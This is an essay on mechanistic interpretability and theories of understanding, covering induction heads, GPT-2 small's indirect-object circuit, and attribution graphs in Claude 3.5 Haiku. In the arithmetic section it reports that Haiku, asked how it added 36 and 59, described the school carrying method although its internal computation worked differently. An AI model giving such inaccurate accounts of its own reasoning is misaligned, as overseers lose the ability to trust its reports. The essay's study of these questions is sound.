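This method needs at least two layers. Without the first head, the stream at position 2 would contain nothing about "Anna". A head that matched "Anna" with "Anna" would attend to position 1, and copying from there would give "Anna Anna". Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to solve the general version of this task.

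### What a specialist can predict

Suppose a researcher ablates the first-layer head. Somebody who knows the toolkit will expect the completion to fail, even though "Velk" is still in the text and the induction head is intact, because position 2 has lost the label that made it match. They will also expect it to fail if the researcher changes only the first "Anna" to "Maria". If the text had mentioned both Anna Velk and Anna Moor, they would expect the head to divide its attention and raise the logits of both surnames. They can work this out without multiplying any matrices, much as a physicist can tell what happens to a heated gas without doing a detailed calculation.

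An outsider who has used a chatbot might expect it to repeat a name, but would have no reason to expect that disabling a head in the first layer would stop a different head from copying, or that this second head attends to "Velk" and not to the earlier "Anna". Even with every weight in the model, they would need to run the experiment to find out. The specialist has learned to ask what an earlier head has added to each position, which also helps with circuits that have nothing to do with names.

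By de Regt's test, the toolkit makes these small models intelligible to people who have learned to use it. But the predictions are qualitative, so the specialist knows that the logit of "Velk" will rise but not by how much. In a larger model, backup heads might compensate for a disabled one. The toolkit also mostly doesn't cover MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they had made much less progress in understanding them.

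### From repeated names to in-context learning

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argue in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads may be the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to predict a text better as more of it becomes available. They measured this ability by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. If the loss on the 500th is lower, the text in between has helped the model predict.

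The researchers tracked 34 transformers through training. In models with at least two layers, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, and induction heads formed during the same short period. One-layer models showed no jump. The researchers then altered the architecture so that each position's key, the vector used for matching, could mix in information from the previous token. This replaces the first head's function and makes induction possible in one layer. With the change, one-layer models showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier than they had without it. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed much of the in-context learning.

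The altered architecture is good evidence because it tests a prediction that follows from the proposed mechanism. But while Olsson and colleagues describe their case for small attention-only models as strong and causal, they describe their case for larger models with MLPs as correlational, since something else that forms during the same period of training could be responsible. They also found heads in a large model that loosely matched the mechanism, for example by attending to the corresponding word in a translation. This suggests how copying might support more abstract tasks, but a few examples can't show that it accounts for most of them.

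In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Crosbie and Shutova disabled a small fraction of the induction heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32 per cent, to near chance. Yin and Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), found instead that learning a task from a few examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in the larger of the 12 language models they studied. The output of a function-vector head represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite of this word", rather than a token to copy. Yin and Steinhardt took account of the fact that some heads score highly as both kinds, which means that ablating the best induction heads may also remove some function-vector heads.

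They also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change later in training. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, Olsson and colleagues could be right that induction heads matter for how in-context learning develops, even though other heads contribute more to it in the finished model. Olsson and colleagues also measured how much loss falls along a long text, while the later study measured how well a model infers a task from examples. Loss can fall because names and phrases repeat, and a model doesn't need that repetition to infer a task.

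De Regt's criterion helps locate the disagreement, which is about whether the explanation fits the observations. The toolkit is equally intelligible to a specialist in both cases, and Yin and Steinhardt use the same concept of a head. The explanation fits very well for repeated sequences in small models, but much less well for few-shot learning in large ones. Someone who can follow the "Anna Velk" example step by step might easily think they understand in-context learning in general, when they understand only one mechanism that contributes to it.

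Feucht and colleagues refined the concept in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) by distinguishing heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. When they ablated the token-copying heads, models tended to paraphrase text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Under the basic account, a model without working induction heads should simply fail to copy. A specialist who learns the distinction can therefore predict behavior, such as this paraphrasing, that nobody could have predicted from the basic account.

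### Objections to de Regt

Kareem Khalifa defends a rival view, on which understanding is knowledge of a correct explanation. Khalifa, Lawler and Shech summarise his exchange with de Regt in their introduction to *Scientific Understanding and Representation*. De Regt argues that understanding requires skills that knowledge doesn't, and that unlike knowledge it can rest on false claims. Khalifa proposes combining the two accounts. He thinks the combined account can answer the first argument in terms de Regt should accept, because it includes the skills de Regt emphasises. It also requires a good explanation to fit the observations at least as well as any rival explanation.

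De Regt is sympathetic but thinks this last requirement can be too restrictive, because scientists can reasonably disagree about what counts as an adequate fit. The dispute over in-context learning partly supports him. An explanation based on induction heads could do well on the loss measure and badly on the few-example measure, and neither measure is obviously the right one. Khalifa's requirement is still useful because it makes researchers compare explanations. For example, ablating induction heads without considering function-vector heads makes the induction explanation look better than it is.

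Khalifa has also objected that de Regt's conditions are too weak, since a just-so story might be intelligible, consistent and compatible with the evidence. A researcher who looked at a few attention patterns and then made up an account of the circuit could have produced such a story. De Regt's conditions exclude it only if we require the account to fit the results of experiments the researcher has not yet run, such as new ablations, as well as the existing observations.

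In *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, Lawler points out that De Regt's criterion requires that an explanation exist, but not that anyone grasp it. De Regt is concerned mainly with scientific communities, and Lawler asks whether it is enough for one scientist to have access to the explanation or whether more people need it. For induction heads, the relevant community is fairly small. It would be misleading to say that "we" understand how small transformers handle repeated names if an engineer who deploys such a model has never heard of key composition.

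Lawler also argues that recognising a theory's consequences is a sign of intelligibility, not a condition for it. That seems right. A specialist can predict the effect of an ablation because the toolkit is usable for them, and the prediction shows other people that it is. On her reading the test is just as useful in practice, but failing it proves little, because someone might understand the circuit through its matrices and be slow at qualitative predictions. She adds that de Regt says understanding comes in degrees, although his criterion doesn't account for them. The example of Feucht and colleagues suggests he could add that one person understands a system better than another if they can recognise more of its consequences.

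Ducheyne offers a historical counterexample. Christiaan Huygens thought gravitational attraction across empty space was absurd. In his own theory, a fast-moving fluid pushes bodies towards the Earth, so gravity works by contact. Yet he was one of the most capable readers of Newton's *Principia*, and he devised a test to decide between the two theories. Pendulum clocks need a shorter pendulum near the equator than in Paris. Huygens attributed this entirely to the Earth's rotation. In Newton's theory, gravity also varies over the surface of a slightly flattened Earth, so the predicted difference is larger. To design the test, Huygens had to know in detail what followed from a theory he considered unintelligible.

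Ducheyne concludes that de Regt and Dieks ask for too much, since scientists can work with a theory that lacks the virtues they value. He reports de Regt's clarification that the criterion covers only the first step in understanding a theory. De Regt could also give a stronger reply. By his own test, Newton's theory was intelligible to Huygens, who recognised its consequences but rejected its account of what the world is like. This reply raises a problem, however, because de Regt defines intelligibility as a value that scientists attribute to a theory, and Huygens used Newton's theory without accepting its central idea. The case suggests that understanding a theory depends more on being able to use it than on approving of it.

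### Other ways to divide a network

An interpretability researcher could be in Huygens's position, able to predict a great deal with the attention-head toolkit while doubting that heads are the right units. The doubt is reasonable because heads are part of the design engineers chose for transformers, and training may give one head several jobs or spread one job across several heads. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), examined every head in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and estimated that at least 90 per cent had several unrelated roles. They also found that some apparently redundant induction heads differ in how much matching text they need before they copy.

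Parameter decomposition drops the assumption that the architecture's parts are the natural ones. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that splits all of a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. The method searches for components that are as simple as possible, with only a few needed on any one input. A component could be a small part of one head, or it could extend over several heads and layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, including some that were spread across layers. It required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey developed a more practical successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), and tested it on slightly larger models.

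Success on toy networks shows how the toolkit could mislead, though not that the method finds the right parts of a language model. Suppose an induction mechanism is split evenly between two heads, one of which also helps with punctuation. Ablating that head would damage punctuation and weaken copying without eliminating it. A researcher who treats heads as the basic units might report a weak induction head with a strange side effect, and still get the next few predictions roughly right. De Regt's test would not expose the mistake, because it checks whether people can derive consequences from a representation, not whether the representation divides the network correctly. Experiments on components smaller than heads could expose it, if removing one stopped the copying without affecting punctuation.

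Better-placed boundaries would not immediately improve anyone's understanding, though. Researchers know from years of practice with heads what to expect when one attends, copies or composes with another. They have no such experience with a component that runs through several layers, so they would have to learn what it does before they could use it to make predictions without running the network.

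## GPT-2 small: one explained behaviour and the whole network

OpenAI's GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, and 124 million parameters. It is tiny by current standards, but unlike the adding networks it learned from ordinary text, and nobody has a theory of everything it learned. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Researchers have since re-examined the paper's circuit for this task more often than any other circuit in a language model, which makes it a good case for asking how far explaining one behaviour well helps anyone understand the whole network.

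### How the circuit finds the name

A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far (Mary, John, John), cross out any name that occurs twice, and give the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads carry out these steps. They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces what one component passes to another and leaves its other effects unchanged. The replacement values came from sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". These sentences have the same grammar but don't indicate the answer, because no name is repeated.

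The heads fall into seven classes.

| Class | Position where it acts | What it attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | mark "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name is repeated, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | give the same signal by another route |
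| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | second "John" | reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | final "to" | names | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | final "to" | varies | copy the answer if researchers ablate the name movers |

The name movers copy almost any name they attend to, so the model's answer depends on which name that is. When the researchers patched the input that the name movers receive from the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads supply both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has the larger effect.

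Induction heads play a different role in this circuit than in the basic account of them. In the "Anna Velk" example, an induction head copied the word that followed the first "Anna". Here its output serves as a pointer to the first "John", and Wang and colleagues did not work out how it does this. They also left the MLPs unexplained. The model could still do the task with any one MLP after the first removed, but not with all of them removed.

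### Three tests

Wang and colleagues measured performance as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", averaged over many sentences. The full model scored 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. They then tested the circuit in three ways.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit matches the model's performance when researchers ablate everything else. The circuit scored within 0.46 of the model, achieving 87 per cent of its performance.

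A faithful circuit can still omit a great deal. If a model contained two identical circuits and either could do the job alone, a researcher who found one of them would get a perfect score. The second test, completeness, therefore removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares what remains. For a set of heads *K*, the gap is:

|score of the circuit without *K* − score of the model without *K*|

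This gap should be small for every *K*. There are far too many possible sets to test them all, so the researchers tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps were small. They then searched for the worst sets by adding one head at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's original score. They could not interpret these sets, most of which mixed heads from several classes.

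A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads such that, once those were removed, removing this head too would change the score. All 26 heads passed, although for some the change was only about 1 per cent of the original score.

A simpler circuit without the backup or negative heads scored within 0.1 of the model, so on faithfulness alone it looked at least as good as the full circuit. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, but on the worst sets the two circuits did about equally badly.

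### Heads that compensate

The researchers discovered the backup heads by ablating all three name movers. They expected the model to fail at the task, but its score fell by only 5 per cent because eight other heads were now contributing to the answer. Four of them had already behaved much like name movers, while one had been tracking the subjects of clauses, a behaviour that would normally favour "John".

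Wang and colleagues guessed that this compensation came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports a similar effect in a larger model recalling facts. When researchers removed one attention layer, another contributed more. That model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) gave a better explanation for some of this compensation by studying a single negative name mover, head 7 in layer 10. Wang and colleagues had speculated that these heads hedge against confident mistakes. According to the paper, this head's main role on all kinds of text is to lower the logit of a word that has already appeared if earlier layers predict it. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", which leaves this head with less to suppress, so part of the lost score returns. Copy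 suppression accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation in one narrow task.

### What 87 per cent measures

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the faithfulness test with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the model did. Ablating at every word position, rather than only at those the circuit leaves out, lowered the scores.

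Even the order of the arithmetic affected the circuit's score. Suppose the model scores 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 1. If we average first, the circuit's 2 is 89 per cent of the model's 2.25. If we first work out a percentage for each sentence, the average of 75 and 200 is 138 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that the percentages for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

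Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, a circuit made up of connections should be tested on connections. Other choices depend on what the researcher wants to explain. Replacing activations with their average over sentences with three unrelated names preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Replacing activations with zeros would destroy that information, and the circuit would then also have to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task.

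The choice of measure can also change a circuit's size. By the measure used in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), three heads are sufficient for this task in GPT-2 small at a threshold of 0.9, and none of the 10,296 possible pairs comes close to that threshold. This doesn't refute the 26-head account, because a few parts can be sufficient in an experiment even when others normally help produce the answer, as with the lone neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example.

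### Sentences that repeat both names

An explanation of a model should help people predict what the model does with sentences unlike those used to develop the explanation. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from less than 1 per cent. Adding a sentence about John did not have this effect. They got the idea for this test from the circuit, though they admit that someone could have thought of it without the circuit.

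Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on sentences in which both names occur twice. The three-step algorithm cannot produce an answer for these sentences, because crossing out repeated names leaves none. The circuit still did better on them than the full model.

| Sentences | Model's score | Circuit's score | Circuit ÷ model |
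|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The test itself caused this result. To run the circuit alone, researchers ablate every path outside it. In this circuit, the only path into the duplicate-token heads starts at the second "John", so those heads never receive the information that "Mary" is also repeated. The circuit therefore suppresses "John" every time, and the ablation in effect determines the answer. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

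When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new sentences, they found all the original heads again, with extra connections from the added words and an overlap of 85 to 92 per cent in the connections. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is fair for the heads. The algorithm generalises less well, since the full model still prefers "Mary" about 89 per cent of the time when both names occur twice. The modular-addition networks showed the opposite pattern, with one description of the algorithm fitting five networks that used different frequencies. In GPT-2 small, researchers can find the same heads in new sentences but need a better description of what those heads compute.

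### The same heads in another task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, point out that if every task had its own circuit, the circuits would be no easier to interpret than the full model. They looked for parts of the IOI circuit in a task about coloured objects. After one solved example, the model reads that there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on the table, and has to give the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small does this badly, so they used the larger GPT-2 medium, after first checking that it has a version of the IOI circuit.

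Of the 32 most important heads in the colour task, 25 also belonged to the IOI circuit. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and later heads copy an answer. The main difference is in the heads between these stages. For names, inhibition heads direct the copying heads away from the wrong answer, while for colours, heads called content gatherers direct them towards the right object. Merullo and colleagues caution that overlap is hard to quantify, and their figure depends on counting only the top 2 per cent of heads.

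GPT-2 medium always chose one of the three colours on the table, but it was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. The researchers forced three of these heads, and one negative mover, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and the copying heads attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit predicts. It is impressive that a circuit for names predicted the effect of an intervention on colours. The intervention could not be used to repair the model, though, because it requires knowing in advance which colours are wrong.

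Other tasks share much less. Merullo and colleagues report essentially no overlap between GPT-2 small's IOI circuit and its circuit for completing a range of years with a later year. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) says researchers should not presume that reuse will hold or fail in a new setting.

### Kästner and Crook on the system as a whole

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that people need to understand how an AI system works as a whole, and that the usual approach to explainable AI, which they call divide-and-conquer, cannot give them this. In this approach, researchers develop many methods of explanation, identify situations in which somebody needs one, and match methods to situations. One method, LIME, lists the features that mattered most to a single decision. Another finds the smallest changes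 that would have reversed a decision, which might help a rejected loan applicant.

Kästner and Crook accept that these methods work for their intended purposes. They object that the results remain unconnected, even if someone applies many methods to one system. None of the methods reveals the system's functional organisation, meaning what its components do and how they work together to produce its behaviour.

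They think safety requires this knowledge because nobody can test a system on every input it might meet. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. Nobody would have predicted this from ordinary reliability tests, and highlighting the label as important would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied CLIP's internal structure found neurons that respond to both images and written words, which made the error easy to explain and similar errors easy to predict. A system that scans for weapons at an airport could have the same weakness.

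Kästner and Crook take their remedy from the life sciences. Biologists break a capacity into simpler functions (decomposition), find the parts that perform them (localisation) and sometimes rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition). They coordinate these activities and revise their hypotheses as results come in. Rabiza (2024) develops the same strategy in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* and adds that decomposition can stop at parts that the people seeking the explanation find unproblematic.

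The main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues in *Distill* on the image classifier InceptionV1. They sorted the neurons in its first five convolutional layers by what each responds to, then traced how neurons that detect lines feed into neurons that detect curves. They used synthetic images to help rule out that the curve neurons recognised only particular curved objects. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following their account of the original, and its responses were very similar to the original's. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, because a wrong account would probably have failed it.

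Nobody in the IOI studies discussed here tried to build a version of the circuit by hand, which would have forced them to specify what each head computes. They ran the circuit in isolation but with GPT-2's own weights, so it could succeed for reasons the researchers had not understood, as it did on sentences that repeat both names.

### Does safety need the whole?

Kästner and Crook show that people need to know more about a system than its record on tests. Whether they need an explanation of the whole system is less clear. The curve detector involves about 50,000 parameters and performs one function. Discovering neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and words explained a dangerous kind of error without explaining the rest of CLIP. Kästner and Crook partly concede this when they reply to the worry that large models are too complex. They say a useful explanation need not be exhaustive,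 and fairly abstract descriptions will sometimes be enough.

It is hard to know when partial explanations are enough. Anyone who relies on one has to assume that nothing outside it will affect the behaviour they care about. This problem arises on a small scale with the IOI circuit, which passed the ordinary completeness checks but then failed badly on sets of heads found by a deliberate search. For a whole network, the search would also have to cover kinds of input that nobody has thought of. Kästner and Crook are therefore right that safety gives people a reason to look beyond the behaviours they have chosen to study, even if a complete account is unattainable.

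### Can circuits add up to GPT-2 small?

The best reason for optimism about explaining the whole network is that circuits share parts. Merullo and colleagues could recognise most of the colour circuit from the IOI study and had only a few new heads to explain. Kästner and Crook expect recurring patterns to make large models more manageable, and argue that findings about one language model may transfer to others.

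But there is no list of GPT-2 small's behaviours to work through. The model predicts the next token of any text, and researchers decide which regularities to treat as a task. Even within the IOI task, the circuit explains only the preference for one name over the other. On average the model gives the right name a probability of 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model completes about 80 per cent of such sentences correctly. This is lower than 99.3 per cent, presumably because the right name has to beat every other word and not only the other name. The circuit was not meant to explain the sentences the model gets wrong in this way.

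Circuits also affect one another. Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 medium does badly on colours because information about which object the question concerns arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use it. If so, the failure depends on the order in which two groups of heads act, and someone could know what each group does without expecting it.

People can explain such relations too, so this does not settle the dispute between Kvanvig and Khalifa over whether understanding a subject is more than having enough good explanations of it. It does show that the explanations would have to cover how circuits interact as well as each circuit on its own.

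One could instead explain the network part by part, since GPT-2 small has a finite number of parts, including 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. *Copy Suppression* describes one head across the full range of training text and explains 76.9 per cent of its effect. The account also makes sense of negative heads that earlier researchers had found separately in several narrow tasks. Few other heads are likely to be as easy to explain, since most seem to have several unrelated roles, and MLPs are harder still. Specialists currently understand several of GPT-2 small's mechanisms and some of the parts those mechanisms share, but not the network as a whole.

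### A theory of training instead

Physicists understand gases without listing the collisions between molecules. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a similar theory of neural networks, which they call learning mechanics. It would start from the training process and predict broad statistical properties of a network's representations, final weights and performance. They point out that researchers already know the architecture, data, objective and learning rule exactly, but that these interact in complex ways, which is the obstacle to a theory.

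They see the beginnings of a theory in five areas of research. Mathematicians can fully solve the training of some simplified networks. Others become tractable in a limit, such as infinite width. Simple empirical laws describe, for example, how performance improves with scale. Researchers can separate the effects of some training settings from the rest of training. Different networks often develop similar representations, which suggests common causes.

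*Same behavior, different mechanism* also examined five models with GPT-2 small's design, which other researchers had trained with one recipe but different random starting points. At a threshold of 0.95, two heads were sufficient for the IOI task in some of the models and three in others. Circuit researchers have to analyse each network separately, and their studies leave open what the networks have in common and why. A theory of training might explain this.

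Learning mechanics would not explain everything, and Simon and colleagues don't claim it would. They compare a theory that described every detail to a map as large as the world. Learning mechanics might predict how well a network like GPT-2 small will model text without identifying which heads find "Mary". They expect it to relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics relates to biology, with each supporting the other.

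The two proposals also differ in how they could help with safety. Learning mechanics aims to predict average behaviour accurately, while Kästner and Crook worry about unusual inputs, such as an apple with a label on it. A theory could predict a network's average error very well without predicting its mistake on the labelled apple. Simon and colleagues hope to help with such problems, partly by giving interpretability researchers firmer foundations, but they describe current understanding of deep learning as primitive, so for now their proposal is a research programme.

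## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku: the record of one run

The circuit that finds "Mary" in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads, and its published description leaves the MLPs unexplained. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts with the MLPs and explains one prompt at a time rather than a behaviour across many prompts. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another and the next token. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the smallest model Anthropic offered to customers. Each graph describes a single run of the network, so it seems to fit what Creel calls run transparency, though her own examples complicate that classification.

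### Building the graph

A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates an MLP. It reads the residual stream at the MLP's layer and predicts what the MLP will add. It has many more units than the MLP, but its training pushes it to use only a few of them on any one token, and researchers treat these units as features. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer but can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

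features at layer *m* = JumpReLU(encoder × stream at layer *m*)

predicted MLP output at layer *n* = sum over layers *m* up to *n* of (decoder from *m* to *n* × features at *m*)

The encoders and decoders are matrices of learned weights. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds the feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and on average 235 of them are active per token.

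The researchers then run Haiku on the prompt they want to explain and record where each attention head attended. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder, hold the attention shares at the recorded values, and add a correction for the transcoder's errors. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt.

Freezing attention simplifies the arithmetic. Normally, changing one feature can alter a head's attention scores, and so the share it copies from each position. With those shares fixed, the head only multiplies what it copies by constants. The researchers also fix the divisors in the network's rescaling steps. With both fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear.

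The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the transcoder's errors, and the possible output tokens. An edge between two features is the direct effect of one on the other:

edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target

The weight adds up all the direct routes between the two features, along the residual stream and through the heads' OV circuits. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. For example, a "Texas" feature might receive these inputs (the numbers are invented):

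| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| "state" feature | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Transcoder error | | | −0.2 |
| Total | | | 2.8 |

If the threshold is 1, the "Texas" feature is active at 2.8. Without the edge from "Dallas", the total would be 0.4 and the feature would be inactive. A reader of the graph can therefore see how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one on this prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers remove the less influential parts and group related features by hand.

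### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by identifying the state and then recalling its capital, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

To label the features, Lindsey and colleagues looked at the texts on which each one is active and the output tokens it promotes. Their "Texas" group contains features for various subjects connected with Texas, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin. One feature in the "say Austin" group is active on text about landmarks in central Texas, but what matters here is that it raises the logit of "Austin". The simplified graph has four main paths:

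- The "Dallas" features, with some help from "state", activate the "Texas" features.
- The "capital" features activate a group that promotes the names of capitals, labelled "say a capital".
- "Texas" and "say a capital" together raise the logit of "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin".
- "Dallas" also has an edge straight to "say Austin".

The fourth path reaches the answer without going through the state. According to the graph, two-step reasoning and something like a memorised association both contributed to the answer.

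Because the graph describes a model containing a transcoder, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. They inhibited a group of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "say a capital" made Haiku continue with words that were not capitals.

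They then replaced the intermediate step. A second prompt asked about the state containing Oakland, and its graph had the same form, with "California" in place of "Texas". The researchers returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports four more swaps of this kind:

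| City in the other prompt | Features put in place of "Texas" | Haiku's answer to the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | Sacramento |
| Savannah | Georgia | Atlanta |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | Victoria |
| Shanghai | China | Beijing |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | Constantinople |

These results are hard to explain if Haiku had only memorised a sentence about Dallas. The prompt still contained "Dallas", and the researchers had not inhibited the features for "Dallas", so the shortcut alone was too weak to keep the answer at "Austin". But the swaps do not show how much the shortcut contributes in a normal run, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. They had to activate the features more strongly for places that are not US states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit this circuit less naturally.

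### Adding 36 and 59

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph divides into parallel paths. One path works with rough sizes: a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a sum near 92. Another uses only the last digits: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

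Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths separately. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the rough one mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same pattern, suppressing the 9 should have produced 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

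Researchers can study these features far more thoroughly than those for Texas, because all the relevant prompts are easy to list. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation on a grid, with one number on each axis. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and one that depends on last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots. The plot completely describes when the feature is active on these prompts.

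They also explain, with an argument that does not depend on the prompt, why Haiku needs features for combinations such as 6 plus 9. Suppose a feature's value before its threshold is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the two pairs of sums have the same four contributions in total. One step therefore cannot produce a feature that is active only when the sum is 5. The network first needs features for particular combinations, which it can then combine into a feature for the sum.

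The combination features also appear outside arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 plus 9 is active in an astronomical table where a measurement begins at minute 6, the previous ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the next number should be 45. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of *Polymer*. The journal's volumes started in 1960, so the year of publication is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Haiku's prediction changed to 1998.

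A feature's role can also vary between prompts, so the graph for one prompt may show only part of what the feature does. In "4 + 5 =", the features for adding 4 and 5 push Haiku to answer 9. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku correctly completes with 27, the same features still promote "9", but features that detect a longer calculation cause later parts of the network to use 9 as an intermediate result.

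### Which kind of transparency?

An attribution graph records many details specific to one run, such as the prompt, the active features and the attention shares. But Creel's run transparency also covers the hardware, which the graph omits. If a chip fault changed an activation, as cosmic rays can change a telescope's data, the graph would include the altered value without any sign of the fault. Two machines that computed the same activations would produce the same graph, even if their hardware were different.

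The graph also provides little of the knowledge about data that Creel has in mind. One of her examples is DeepDream, a Google tool that generates images of what a classifier has learned to detect. Its images of dumbbells included arms, which revealed that the training photographs usually showed someone lifting them. Creel counts this as an increase in run transparency, although the images do not describe any particular run. The Dallas graph shows which features were active, but not what in Haiku's training data produced them.

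LIME explains individual decisions, and she puts it under functional transparency even though its simple linear model reveals nothing about the classifier's internal structure. She thinks LIME's short list of important factors gives "the parts of the algorithm used to make the particular decision", which can help doctors judge a diagnosis, whereas a full trace of the classifier's calculations would be useless to them. The list can also expose mistakes, such as treating toe injuries as a sign of myopia.

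Functional transparency is knowledge of a system's algorithm, structural transparency is knowledge of its structure, and run transparency is knowledge of its execution on a machine with certain data. A person can know some of these things about one case or all cases, so an explanation doesn't count as run transparency just because it covers only one. An attribution graph fits best under functional transparency, limited to a single prompt. It also gives some structural transparency, because every feature has a layer, a token position and a direction in Haiku's residual stream, though the graph doesn't identify the neurons involved.

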